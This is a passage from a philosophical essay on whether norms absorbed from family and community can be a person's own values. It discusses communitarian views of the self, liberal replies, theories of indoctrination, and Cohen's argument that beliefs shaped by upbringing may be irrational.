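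This reply excludes the fanatic who refuses to think, but not one who is clear-headed. A militiaman might say that nothing forces him to fight, that he would leave if the cause changed and that he chooses every day to stay. De Beauvoir recognised a similar problem in what she calls the adventurer, who throws himself into conquest or war for the love of action. He doesn't pretend his ends are absolute, and she concedes that if existentialism considered only the individual's point of view, he would be its perfect hero. She condemns him because he treats other people as instruments. She also thinks he will end up dependent on whatever regime gives him money, weapons and soldiers.

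She may be right about the adventurer, but that is a reason to condemn the militiaman's cause, not to deny that it is his own.

### Choice without prior standards

If people create their values by choosing, they seem to have no grounds for choosing one value over another. Sartre traces a person's projects back to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Paul Sartre* calls a spontaneous original choice. De Beauvoir says this choice occurs before any reason, and compares it to the arbitrary way the Calvinist God grants grace. A value that someone picked for no reason seems hardly more her own than one her parents picked for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Sartre's account of freedom is too radical to be plausible, because even without God people may have a nature that influences what they want.

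Sartre gave part of an answer in 1943. He accepted that people choose against a background of earlier commitments, so someone who could have acted differently should also ask what else about themselves would have had to change. Miriam could eat on the next fast day, but for her it might mean becoming a different kind of mother, daughter and neighbour. This explains why a deep norm can feel unavoidable when it isn't. But in his view those earlier commitments were also choices, so the same problem arises for the first of them.

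Sartre later rejected the idea of unconditioned freedom as nonsense. In an interview published decades after *Being and Nothingness*, he described a human being as totally conditioned by society, yet able to give back something different from what society put in. This is closer to de Beauvoir's view that people always decide what to be based on what they have been, and to Heidegger's inherited possibilities. A person can then judge one absorbed norm by others, as on Watson's view. The fashion student, whose parents also taught her to care about fairness, might question the importance of her looks when she notices that nobody judges her brother by his.

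The revised view is much more believable, and it no longer requires anyone to choose without any prior values. But it also gives up the idea that things matter because we choose them. Charles Taylor argues, against the ideal of deciding everything for oneself, that a choice can be significant only if some things matter whether or not the chooser wants them to. The student can take responsibility for acting on fairness even though she did not decide that fairness would matter.

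## The communitarian view that shared norms make up the self

Taylor's point about choice is part of a larger argument about where people get the standards they judge by. The communitarians, a group of philosophers who criticised liberal political theory in the 1980s, point out that a person needs standards to examine her norms. Their argument has four steps.

1. To accept or reject a norm on reflection, a person needs standards to judge it by.
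2. She gets those standards, and the concepts in which she states them, from a language and a community.
3. She therefore judges any absorbed norm by other things she has absorbed.
4. So no self exists apart from her absorbed norms that could accept or reject them all.

If this is right, nobody can sort her norms into those that came from society and those that came from herself, because the self that did the sorting would come from society too. Wolf said something similar about JoJo, but the communitarians don't regard it as a misfortune. (Critics gave them their name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism*, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer call themselves liberals, Michael Sandel prefers "republican", and Alasdair MacIntyre denied ever having been a communitarian.)

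Step 2 is mostly true but overstated. A child doesn't need a community to teach her that a beating hurts, and Huck felt for Jim although everyone around him taught him not to. Cohen (2000) argues in *Does Communitarianism Require Individual Independence?* that MacIntyre, Taylor and Sandel all rely on something in individuals that is independent of their communities. Pain and sympathy are plausible candidates, but they don't determine what a person concludes. To conclude that her husband was wronging her, Vasanti needed an idea such as that of a right, which people learn from one another.

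### Sandel, MacIntyre and Taylor on the self

Sandel was criticizing the liberal philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people have a supreme interest in forming, pursuing and revising their own plans of life. Sandel replied that this makes sense only for an "unencumbered self". In a passage that Mises Daily quotes, he describes a self that is always separate from its aims and already formed before it acquires any of them. It can adopt and discard values as it chooses. Such a self could have no constitutive ends, which are commitments so essential that abandoning them would call into question who one is.

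In Sandel's view, the rule that family comes first is Elena's own because it helps make her the person who is deciding whether to take the job. Asking whether she endorses the rule, he thinks, treats it as a possession she could give up. She never chose to love her father, and it would be odd to think she should have. To decide about the job, she has to work out what being his daughter means, as well as what she wants.

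Sandel is right that many people could not describe themselves without mentioning such ties. But "who I am" can mean either the person I am or my idea of that person, and constitutive ends make up only the idea, which can change, though painfully. A sergeant who leaves the army after twenty-five years may say that he is no longer himself, but he is still the same man, and he misses the army. This distinction weakens the case for treating constitutive ends as a person's own values. A girl whose teachers always called her stupid may build her whole idea of herself around that judgment without their contempt becoming one of her values.

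MacIntyre emphasises history. In the chapter of *After Virtue* that *Historical communities, moral identity and the quest for a virtuous life* (2020) transcribes, he writes that everyone begins as somebody's child, a citizen of some city and a member of some trade or clan, and that the debts and obligations inherited with these roles are a person's moral starting point. He sees each person's life as a story that is always part of the story of the communities they come from. He criticises the American who says that he never owned any slaves, and the young German who thinks that being born after 1945 makes Nazi crimes irrelevant to his relationship to Jews today. MacIntyre thinks that both, like Sartre, regard the self as detachable from its past.

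These examples are convincing about responsibility, but they also show that a person can be responsible for a history without sharing the values that produced it. The German may inherit a duty to remember his country's history and make amends for it, and in that sense the history is his, even though he loathes the norms behind it.

MacIntyre says that rebelling against an identity is one way of expressing it, and that people who find their moral identity in a community need not accept its moral limits. They have to start from somewhere in particular, and they search for the good by moving on from there. He thinks they are mistaken if they imagine they can escape into principles that belong to human beings as such.

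Taylor argues that people can't make something important just by deciding that it is. If someone defined herself by having exactly 3,732 hairs on her head, nobody would understand her unless she could connect the number with something that matters, such as her society's belief that it is sacred. Taylor calls the background against which things matter a horizon, and he thinks people find their horizons already in place.

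He also used this point against Sartre, who had described a student in occupied France torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If the student's choice gave each claim its force, he could have ended his dilemma by deciding that his mother didn't matter. He couldn't do that, just as Elena can't make her decision easier by declaring her father unimportant.

For Taylor, identity consists largely of the evaluations "out of which we reflect and evaluate as persons" (quoted in the essay *Charles Taylor*). Benson thought the fashion student's ideal of beauty might not be her own because it went so deep. Taylor's view is almost the reverse, since he treats the standards a person judges by as the closest thing she has to a self. But he can't think that depth is always enough to make a standard her own, because he takes seriously the modern view that a demeaning picture of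 a group can damage its members when they absorb it.

### From dependence to authority

The four steps support the weak conclusion that nobody judges a norm from outside every norm. A much stronger conclusion would be that shared norms have authority over the people they formed. If that were true, Elena's aunts could tell her that she must stay because the family made her who she is.

Even if shared norms help make up a person's self, it doesn't follow that she must obey them. Suppose Elena learned to talk from her father. She can't tell him that he is wrong without using words he taught her, but he may still be wrong. To reach the stronger conclusion, a communitarian needs the further premise that a norm's part in forming someone gives her a decisive reason to obey it.

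People often owe something to those who raised them, but this doesn't establish the premise, because the debt depends on having received something good. JoJo doesn't owe his father a career of torture in return for his training. Even if a community's standards are the only ones its members have, so that no others could apply to them, those standards can conflict. A community that teaches obedience usually teaches honesty and mercy too, and when these conflict, members can't decide which to follow on the grounds that their community taught it, because it taught all of them.

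The good of belonging is a better defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* describes a vital interest in decent communal life, which can conflict with people's interest in living as they choose and doesn't always have to give way to it. This gives Elena a real reason to stay. But she can weigh it against other reasons, and it depends on whether the community is decent, so it doesn't give the community authority over her. In *Moral Agency, Commitment, and Impartiality*, Neera Badhwar argues that even if moral agents are always situated somewhere, it doesn't follow that their political community comes first in morality. Honneth (1995), in *The Limits of Liberalism*, thinks that communitarians can go on tying self-realization to shared values only if they adopt a normative concept of ethical life. That requires a view about which shared ways of life deserve support,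 and the fact that a way of life is shared doesn't show that it does.

A norm can also have authority over a person without being her own. Even if Daniel had a duty to keep his community's fast, he still wouldn't value it. The weak conclusion bears more directly on ownership, because it means that a person has no unabsorbed standards that would be more truly hers. But it doesn't follow that every absorbed norm is her own, since Daniel absorbed the same fast as Naomi, on the same street, and doesn't value it.

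### Kymlicka on questioning norms one at a time

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian liberal, accepts the weak conclusion. He agrees that activities have worth for people because their culture makes them significant, and that people choose from a range of lives they didn't choose. He denies only that any of this inheritance is beyond question, writing that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A person can question any one value, but has to rely on others to do it. Elena, for example, can use her belief in fairness to question why only daughters nurse the sick, and later use what she learned at her father's bedside to question her idea of fairness.

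Communitarians answer that people seldom question their norms in this way. People act mostly out of habit and reflect mainly when something goes wrong. A marriage would not last long if the couple kept asking whether they trusted each other. Kymlicka can accept this, because he wants people to be able to question a norm, even if they rarely do. A woman who is miserable in her marriage has a strong interest in being able to ask whether her tradition is right about what makes a good wife.

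Kymlicka's reply works less well when norms reinforce one another. Suppose a sect teaches that women judge badly, that doubt comes from the devil, and that outsiders lie. If a woman begins to doubt the first teaching but still believes the other two, she has reason to distrust both her doubt and anyone who shares it. The same thing happens whichever teaching she questions first, so she keeps all three as long as she judges each by the other two. She may need some experience that the teachings don't account for, such as meeting an outsider who turns out to be honest. Kymlicka has shown that people can in principle revise their values piecemeal, but how much a particular person can revise this way depends on what else she has learned.

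### Christman and Korsgaard on identities people cannot choose

Some attachments may be impossible to give up. A psychoanalyst might say this of a person's love for her mother, and an anthropologist might say that an Inuit man can't simply decide to stop being Inuit. Such cases count against Kymlicka if he means that everyone can revise every attachment.

Christman gives up the liberal idea that autonomous people can form and dissolve their social ties at will, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People don't join a race or a gender the way they might join a club, and some people's commitments define them so completely that requiring them to be able to reject those commitments would be unrealistic. Under Christman's test of non-alienation, being unable to change part of one's identity undermines autonomy only if one is alienated from that part.

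Two hypothetical brothers, Karim and Yusuf, grew up with a code of family honour, and neither can help feeling disgraced when their niece marries outside the clan. Karim thinks the feeling is right, but Yusuf, who thinks it is poisonous, apologises to his niece and still can't bring himself to attend the wedding. For Christman, Yusuf lacks autonomy in this respect and Karim may have it, though neither can change how he feels.

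This answer works well for bodies and native languages but less well for norms, because a norm can be mistaken. Karim may be at home with his code only because he has never been able to consider that it might be wrong, whereas a woman who can't unlearn Portuguese has nothing to reconsider. Christman's condition against distorted reflection gives some protection against this problem. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) includes among its examples of distortion regularly punishing someone's curiosity about other ways of living and training her skills for a single role. Christman also suggests asking whether a person can realistically imagine choosing otherwise if she came to value the alternative. So Karim need not be able to abandon the code, but he should be able to imagine an uncle enjoying the wedding without concluding that the man is mad.

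Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, also ties norms to identity, but gives the individual more authority over them than Sandel does. She uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which a person values herself, such as "daughter", "nurse" or "Catholic". Each identity rules out certain actions, and a person is obliged not to do something if doing it would mean giving up an identity she values. For Korsgaard, being a daughter obliges Elena because she values herself as one, and it is not enough that her family gave her the role. Korsgaard adds that people, because they are human, need some practical identities to have any reasons to act. She concludes that anyone who values her own roles is committed to valuing humanity, in herself and in others, and to giving up roles that conflict with it.

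G. A. Cohen objected to Korsgaard that a Mafioso might value himself as a man of honour and so have an obligation to kill. Korsgaard accepted that his code does oblige him in a sense, but thought that if he reflected far enough, he would find he had to give up the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this kind of answer. The Mafioso himself may never reflect that far, and if the obligation depends instead on the reflection of an ideally reasonable version of him, it is doubtful that he is the one imposing it.

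The problem concerns what he ought to do. We can still say that the code is his own, since he values himself as someone who keeps it. Korsgaard's idea also helps with Daniel. If he values himself as a loyal son, his loyalty is his own, and fasting is only the way he happens to express it. If he merely dreads the guilt, even the loyalty may not be his own.

### The women's mosque movement in Cairo

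For *Politics of Piety* (2005), the anthropologist Saba Mahmood did fieldwork in the mid-1990s among women in Cairo who met in mosques to teach one another scripture and the conduct it requires. The women wanted to be modest, patient and God-fearing, and many thought they weren't yet. One noticed that she lacked shyness, which the women regarded as a virtue, so she began to act shy. She felt like a hypocrite at first, but she came to believe that acting shy would eventually teach her to feel shy. The women thought of the veil in the same way. Someone might be embarrassed by it at first, but wearing it would eventually make her uncomfortable without it.

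The women Mahmood studied in Cairo followed a norm in order to acquire the desire that went with it. Aristotle similarly described virtue as something people acquire by practising it. Critics of absorbed norms often imagine the opposite order, in which a woman already has a desire and a norm then blocks or bends it. Mahmood used the Cairo case against feminists who recognize women's agency only when women resist, because she thought agency can also consist in living up to a norm.

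Frankfurt's theory handles an adult who joins the movement fairly well. She wants to want modesty, and wants that desire to govern her behavior. Elster would probably call this character planning, and many people do something similar when they take up running in the hope of coming to like it. Her later approval is harder to interpret. The exercises are meant to make her approve of modesty, so if she approves after five years, this mainly shows that they worked. Her decision to start is better evidence that the value is her own, because she made it before the training had changed her.

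A girl whose mother dresses her modestly from the age of five makes no such decision. But, like JoJo, she has no earlier values that her upbringing could have distorted. In another family she would have had other wishes, but other norms would have formed them, and they aren't hidden inside her now. A critic can still complain that the rules burden women more than men, or that nobody allowed the girl to ask about them, without assuming that she has a hidden self that never learned the norm.

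The mosque women's case doesn't support the strong communitarian conclusion. They followed the norm of modesty because they believed God commands it, and they criticised other Egyptians for treating religious duties as mere custom. If a philosopher had told them that modesty bound them because their society had formed them, they would have thought he misunderstood why they followed it.

### Subordination, mixed upbringings and leaving

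Walzer suggested that the Indian caste system might be just by its own standards if people there shared a single, hierarchical set of meanings. Few readers found the example attractive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and many Indian thinkers regard caste as a legacy to overcome. It is also hard to know how far people share such meanings. Those at the bottom may keep quiet because objecting is dangerous, or because each wrongly believes that the others accept the system, like the veiled women in Bicchieri's example. Even if a street sweeper sincerely sees himself as caste rules describe him, the rules have shaped how he sees himself without giving him a reason to obey them.

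MacIntyre describes a living tradition as a long argument, partly about the tradition's purpose, so a woman who says that the elders have misread scripture is taking part in it. One of Mahmood's subjects, Abir, argued this way when her less devout husband objected to her religious classes. She appealed to duties that he also professed to believe in, and he eventually gave up trying to stop her. But she could not have appealed to the same norms if she had wanted to stop praying and learn to dance. A community can also keep some members out of the argument by never teaching them to read the tradition's texts. MacIntyre's later work examines how a community helps people become what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* calls independent practical reasoners, and many communities have done this for their sons but not their daughters.

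People with mixed upbringings pose a simpler problem for the strong conclusion. Mei lived in Singapore until she was twelve and then in Sydney. In Singapore she learned that children must look after their elderly parents except in the most extreme circumstances, and the law there requires them to give financial support. Her friends in Sydney taught her that adults should live their own lives. Both places formed her, so if the norms that form a person have authority over her, she has to obey both sets, even where they conflict. She can only work out what she owes her parents by testing parts of each upbringing against parts of the other, much as Kymlicka describes. Her case is not that unusual, since MacIntyre's own list of communities includes family, city, profession, tribe and nation, and these seldom agree about everything.

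Martha left a closed farming sect at thirty. For two years she hardly knew what she liked, whom to trust or what was worth doing. Taylor would expect this from someone who has lost her horizon, and it suggests that Sandel is right about how deeply such norms can shape a person. But Martha used the sect's own teaching to leave. The elders had taught her never to lie, and she caught them lying about money. MacIntyre could say that her rebellion expressed her identity. Ten years later she seldom thinks about the sect, and that description no longer fits. If he still insisted on it, nothing she did could count as breaking away from the sect.

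Martha now says that the sect's values were never really hers. She may be wrong, since she is judging them by the values that replaced them, just as her sister, who stayed, judges the sect by the values it taught them both. Baumann argues that theories of autonomy should consider how people develop their identities and free themselves from others over time. If we do this, we can say that obedience was Martha's own value at twenty, when she taught it to the younger children and meant it, and that it had stopped being hers by the time she left.

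## Where ordinary upbringing ends and indoctrination begins

Martha had no say in the childhood that taught her to value obedience, but nobody chooses their first values. A four-year-old can't consent to her first values or assess them, and they help form the standards she will use later. If lacking a say were enough to make a value alien, nobody would ever have had a value of her own, so some shaping that the child didn't choose must be harmless. Anyone who thinks a value's history helps determine whether it is a person's own therefore has to explain which shaping is harmless, and what was wrong with the dean's treatment of Beth if parents may do something similar to a child.

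### Peters's paradox and the first self

The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters described the same difficulty for teachers, calling it the paradox of moral education (quoted in Abdullayeva, 2020, *Educating for Autonomy*). Teachers want to produce people who act rationally, intelligently and with some spontaneity. But Peters concluded from the work of psychologists such as Jean Piaget that reasons have very little effect on young children, who think of rules as external and unalterable. Children therefore have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition", and the problem is how to give them habits that won't stunt their reasoning later.

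Peters answered that some habits are intelligent. A boy may take off his shoes at the door only because everyone does. If he comes to see that this keeps the floor clean, he can work out for himself what to do in a house with an earth floor. Abdullayeva objects that this explains how an upbringing can make people competent, but not how it can give them values of their own. A woman may question her religion, defend it and adapt its rules to new situations, although her parents chose it for her. Teaching children to question everything doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to instil that habit too. Jeremy Bentham and James Mill trained James's son, John Stuart Mill, in rational analysis from an early age, and during a depression he came to feel that the habit was alien to him. He later recommitted himself to the utilitarianism they had taught him, this time based on his own experience.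 A value that others instilled can apparently become a person's own.

In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Robert Noggle compares addictions and implanted desires to a usurper who seizes power from within a state. Parents who give a newborn her first values aren't usurpers, because she has no self yet to overthrow. As Abdullayeva reports his argument, Noggle thinks the puzzle about first values comes from assuming that a value can be authentic only if it derives from another authentic value. He rejects this assumption because it requires a self that created itself, which would have to exist before it existed. He thinks a child starts out as a sort of psychological "soup", from which a self gradually forms as her beliefs and preferences become stable and she learns to reflect on them. From then on, a change is authentic if it develops out of what was already there, as when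 someone gives up her belief in God because she can't reconcile it with the suffering she sees. Brainwashing an adult differs from raising a child because it destroys an existing self.

Noggle accepts that even a bad upbringing can give people values of their own. He describes Edgar, whose father is a crime boss and encourages him to be violent and selfish, much as JoJo's father did. He also describes Olivia, who grows up believing that women are naturally subservient and wants above all to be a housewife. Noggle is outraged at what their parents did to them, but he thinks their values are their own because the upbringing did not suppress a better self.

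Abdullayeva replies that Olivia can't be autonomous if she is psychologically unable to resist her wish to be submissive. But that inability alone doesn't prove that she lacks autonomy, as Naomi's fast shows. Abdullayeva also suggests that a child's first values are neither authentic nor inauthentic until the child can take some attitude to them, which seems a sensible amendment.

A more serious difficulty for Noggle is that selves form gradually. Suppose a six-year-old loves drawing and his stepfather shames him out of it. The boy doesn't yet have a stable set of central beliefs and preferences, but he has lost something that was his. If Noggle protects only fully formed selves, he has no grounds to object to the shaming. If he protects any settled preference, his argument excuses only what parents do in the first few years, and most upbringing happens later.

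### Judging an upbringing by the adult it produces

Stefaan Cuypers and Ishtiyaque Haji look forward instead, to what the child will be able to do as an adult. On the criterion that Abdullayeva quotes from Cuypers, a child's first beliefs and values are authentic, as far as responsibility is concerned, if they

- include everything she needs in order to become morally responsible for her behaviour,
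- include nothing that will undermine her responsibility for what she does because of them, and
- reached her by methods that won't undermine it either.

A child needs some sense that other people's pain matters, so her parents don't threaten her autonomy by instilling it. But if they beat her until she can't even consider disobeying, they may leave her unable to control what she does as an adult.

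Abdullayeva thinks this criterion is too strict. A responsible person has to know right from wrong, so on Cuypers's view an education for autonomy must teach morality. Abdullayeva thinks an autonomous person might care only about art or money. This objection is weak, because someone can know that theft is wrong and still devote her life to painting. More seriously, Cuypers's account is circular, because it explains authenticity by responsibility but also makes authenticity a condition of responsibility, along with moral knowledge and control. He could avoid the circle by asking only whether the upbringing leaves the child with moral knowledge and control, but these are forms of competence. Olivia may have both, and it would still be unclear why her wish to serve would then be her own.

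Joel Feinberg also looks to the future adult. He argues that children have rights "in trust", which adults must keep for them until they are old enough to use them, and which parents can violate years before then. He calls these rights, taken together, the right to an open future. Schinkel's *Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education* quotes him as wanting the state to insist that all children become acquainted with "a great variety of facts" and with differing accounts of how people live. Abdullayeva adopts the right to an open future as her solution to Peters's paradox. She argues that if educators keep a child's important options open, the child will be able to make authentic choices later, and educators need not worry about authenticity separately.

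No upbringing can keep every option open. Parents who wait until their daughter can decide for herself whether to play the violin have probably ruled out a career as a soloist. Feinberg protects only "key" options, so someone has to decide which ones are key. Schinkel argues that a liberal state can't make autonomy-promoting education compulsory by appealing to one conception of a good life, and he thinks liberals leave too little room for other acceptable kinds of education. Having many options is different from owning one's values. A farmer's daughter who learned only farming has too few careers open to her, but her love of the land may be entirely her own.

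### Five criteria and two children

Indoctrination is, roughly, teaching beliefs or values in a way that leaves people unable to question them later. Philosophers disagree about what makes teaching indoctrination. In *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines*, Dahlbeck (2021) surveys the main proposals, which define it by the teacher's intention, the method, the content, the closed-mindedness it produces or the wider system of teaching.

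Two examples can test them. Sam's parents praise him when he owns up to something, and he has seen them return the extra money when a shop gives them too much change. Leah, Martha's niece, is growing up in the sect that Martha left, and the elders teach her that doubting its doctrine is a sin. Most people would say that the elders are indoctrinating Leah but Sam's parents are not indoctrinating him.

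The teacher's intention doesn't reliably separate ordinary upbringing from indoctrination. Merry holds in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs* that parents who answer a young child's question about what happens when you die indoctrinate her only if they hope to establish unshakable beliefs. But Sam's parents may well hope that his honesty will be unshakable, while Leah's mother may repeat the elders' warnings out of habit, with no such hope. According to Dahlbeck, the philosopher of education John White attributes the intention to the people who run a system and want to prevent reflection, and regards the ordinary teacher as one of their victims. However, a rule against doubt may not have had a designer. It may have survived because sects without such a rule lost their young people.

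Indoctrination can't be distinguished from ordinary upbringing by whether its methods bypass the child's reason. Praise and example also bypass reason, at least when Sam is three, and Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena point out that people can be indoctrinated without such methods. Leah's uncle, for example, could give her only arguments, all for one side, and a prepared answer to anything an outsider might say.

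The difference between teaching the sect's doctrine and teaching honesty can't just be that the doctrine is controversial, because a teacher who humiliates every pupil who asks how we know that the earth goes round the sun is indoctrinating them in something true. *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022) offers a better criterion based on content, under which people are indoctrinated when they become closed-minded because of "epistemically insulating content", such as the claim that it is wrong to consider the alternatives seriously. This describes Leah's lessons, and it can apply to liberal and democratic beliefs as well as religious ones. It doesn't cover a girl whose father stops speaking to her for days whenever she disagrees with him (psychologists call this parental conditional regard). She has learned no doctrine about doubt, but she may be as afraid of doubting as Leah is.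 *Indoctrination, Insulation, and Closed-Minded Belief* would include her if she has come to believe that she will lose his affection by questioning, because it allows the insulating belief to discourage questioning for any reason, not just a moral or intellectual one.

Callan and Arena define indoctrination by its result, which is closed-minded belief. A person believes something closed-mindedly, in their view, if she is unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons against it because she is too attached to its being true. By this definition, an inspiring teacher who welcomes every objection to Marx could still indoctrinate a pupil who becomes so devoted to Marx that he can't consider any criticism of him. Elders who treat all the girls in their community alike would also have failed to indoctrinate one who rebels at sixteen, even if they succeeded with those who stayed. The definition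 also needs a standard for when someone is "too attached" to a belief, because some people would admire a person who refuses to consider that a lie could ever be right.

Rebecca Taylor, who also takes part in the debate that Dahlbeck surveys, considers the whole system of teaching in which people with authority help produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. This suits Leah's case, since her mother, the elders and the neighbours may each contribute only a little. But teenagers can close one another's minds by mocking every doubt, even when none of them has authority over the others. Sam also grows up within a system, since he encounters praise for honesty at school, in his storybooks and from his grandparents.

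These criteria are mainly about beliefs, but an upbringing also shapes feelings and habits. Wareham (2024), in *Noncognitive religious influence and initiation*, discusses a man who says he knows that masturbation is perfectly all right but has been conditioned to feel repelled by it. She argues that such influence can damage a person's autonomy even if it doesn't interfere with the rationality of his beliefs. Daniel's guilt is a similar case.

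### Pavel's case against drawing a line

The political philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel thinks it is a mistake to search for a criterion for indoctrination. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, January 2026), she begins by asking what a teacher should put on a classroom wall. A national flag favours one idea of belonging, and adding other countries' flags starts new arguments. A teacher in Idaho was reprimanded for a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here". Bare walls also shape children. It is also unclear what it would mean for seven-year-olds to be suitably open-minded about whether everyone is welcome.

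Pavel's main argument is more general. Children learn to reason through non-rational influences, such as picking up a language, joining in family practices, acquiring habits of discipline and becoming attached to people and things. Nobody could justify all of these influences rationally, because each justification would need another. Any definition that counts non-rational influence as indoctrination will therefore include influences without which nobody could think critically. Pavel adds that people who argue about indoctrination are often avoiding the harder question of what schools should teach.

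Dahlbeck draws on Spinoza to reach a similar conclusion. He thinks that other people's ideas both limit and enable the thinking of anyone who lives among them, and that some indoctrination may even be useful because human reason is weak.

Pavel is right that the origins of reasoning are partly non-rational, and this defeats any criterion that forbids all non-rational teaching. But it doesn't follow that all such teaching has the same effect on a child's later ability to reason. Every diet affects how a child grows, and some diets stunt her. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, accordingly treat indoctrination as a matter of degree. They list five practices that are typical of it:

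- discouraging critical questions,
- presenting belief as loyalty to the group,
- teaching children to trust those who agree and distrust those who don't,
- attaching pride to belief and shame or fear to disbelief, and
- repeating the doctrine far more often than learning it requires.

Sam's parents attach pride to honesty and no doubt repeat themselves. The elders do all five things to Leah.

DiPaolo and Simpson also consider a father who frightens his toddler away from a hot stove. He doesn't bypass her reason, since she can't yet follow the explanation, and her fear won't stop her from understanding stoves later. Telling a child that people who give up their faith go to hell is different because it unnecessarily bypasses or inhibits the child's capacity for rational thought.

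One way to measure this difference is by how much a lesson makes a person suffer for questioning it later. The person may feel fear or shame, lose someone's love, or have learned to distrust anyone who might help. This is separate from the punishment for breaking the norm. Sam's parents could punish every lie severely and still enjoy arguing with him about whether to tell his grandmother that her cake is awful. For Leah, doubt itself is the offence. She suffers for it before she can find out whether it is justified, and she can't avoid this by keeping quiet, because she believes that God knows her thoughts.

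This measure also gives a reasonable result for the parents who raise their daughter to find cruelty repellent. Reading a defence of torture may pain her, but if the pain comes from imagining the victims, she can read on. If her parents had taught her that only a monster would open such a book, they would have done to her on a small scale what the elders do to Leah, even though they were right about torture.

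Pavel is right that the measure isn't neutral, since the elders would deny that being able to question one's values is worth anything. He is also right that it doesn't set a threshold above which teaching becomes indoctrination. But we can use it to compare Sam's lessons with Leah's without first deciding whether the sect's doctrine is true, and parents who accept the comparison can act on it by making it easier for their children to question what they are taught.

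When someone is terrified of questioning a value, the fact that she still holds it is weaker evidence that it is her own, as it was in Oshana's example, where there was no exit. Leah couldn't consider rejecting the doctrine without terror, so if she has never rejected it, we can infer little about what she would conclude on reflection. Her fear doesn't prove that the value belongs to someone else, and at thirty she may care about the doctrine as deeply as anyone cares about anything.

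### "You only believe that because of how you grew up"

Sam and Leah may both hear this remark one day, and it might seem to give them a reason to drop what they learned. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal, worried that it did. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he imagines identical twins separated at birth. They meet at twenty, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then each realises that if they had grown up in the other's home, they would almost certainly have the other's religion.

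Cohen turns this into an argument with three premises.

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival thing if you know that you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason to if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than those other people have for the rival belief.
3. Many people who keep the beliefs they grew up with can easily come to see that what explains why they hold them, rather than the rival beliefs, is their upbringing and not better grounds.

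It follows that these beliefs are irrational. Cohen argues that the quality of the twins' thinking doesn't explain why they differ, though he doesn't deny that they have reasons and have thought about them. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round is in a better position, because he can show that his grounds are better than a flat-earther's.

The problem extends beyond religion and politics. In 1961 Cohen chose to study philosophy at Oxford rather than Harvard, mainly because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish statements that are true by virtue of their meaning from those that are true for more substantial reasons, a distinction that philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly reject. Cohen read the arguments on both sides carefully and decided Oxford was right, but he found it hard to believe he would have decided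 the same way at Harvard. He was not sure his argument was sound, and he didn't give up his convictions.

Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, rejects the third premise, arguing that people who have reflected on a belief usually think their grounds are better, so they don't realise they lack good reason for it. Boot also distinguishes what first caused a belief from what sustains it now, and holds that only what sustains it affects whether keeping it is rational. He imagines Harry, who studies at Harvard but adopts the Oxford view after reflection, and Gerald, who learns it at Oxford and keeps it after reflection. Cohen's argument seems to imply that Gerald is irrational but Harry is not, although they hold the same belief.

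Cohen could reply that his second premise also applies to Harry if Harry can't show that his grounds are better than those of his friends at Harvard. This would remove the inconsistency, but it would also make nearly every disagreement between equally well-informed people irrational. Boot concedes that upbringing shapes both people's beliefs and the standards they use to reflect on them. He concludes that people may keep the beliefs they grew up with but shouldn't be certain of them. This seems about right for someone like Sam, whose upbringing left him free to look for better grounds.

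Leah has a stronger reason for doubt. DiPaolo and Simpson argue that indoctrination, as people practise it, produces more false beliefs than true ones. Even a devout believer should agree, because she thinks most groups that indoctrinate their children teach them the wrong religion or ideology. So if she discovers that she was indoctrinated, she should lower her confidence, much as she would on learning that a surprising headline came from a satirical newspaper. But this reasoning works only for the doctrines on which such groups disagree. Martha's elders taught her the rule against lying as rigidly as everything else. Since most other groups teach the same rule, the argument gives her little reason to doubt it.

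Learning where a value came from threatens it even less when it doesn't compete with other people's values. Cohen observes that we accept the power of the past over our feelings more easily than its power over our beliefs. Elena would have loved a different father if she had grown up in a different family, but realizing this gives her no reason to love her father less, because her love doesn't imply that he is better than other fathers. The rule that daughters must nurse their parents, however, makes a claim about how people should live, so she has reason to reconsider it when she notices that other families do without it. She may then decide that the rule is mistaken, but she would be changing her own mind. Cohen feared that his egalitarianism might be irrational, but he still described it as his own.

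## What studies of felt ownership and lay judgment show

When Cohen called his egalitarianism his own, he was describing his attitude to it, and psychologists have asked many thousands of people to describe theirs. Much of this research uses self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They hold that all people need autonomy, competence and close relationships to do well. They define autonomy as acting willingly and fully endorsing what one does, which is different from independence, so Agnes could act autonomously in their sense while obeying her superior.

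### Four kinds of motive and one score

*The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (Assor, Roth and Deci, 2004) describes four types of regulation, which differ in how far a person has internalized her reason for acting.

- In external regulation, she acts because of rewards, punishments or demands, as Ruth does when she fasts for the neighbours.
- In introjected regulation, she acts to feel worthy or to avoid guilt and shame, as Daniel does.
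- In identified regulation, she acts because she thinks the behaviour is important, as Naomi does.
- In integrated regulation, she has also fitted its importance together with her other values and the rest of who she is.

Deci and Ryan call the first two controlled and the last two autonomous. ("Identified" here is closer to Watson's idea of valuing something than to Frankfurt's identification, since Frankfurt thinks people can identify with desires they consider trivial.)

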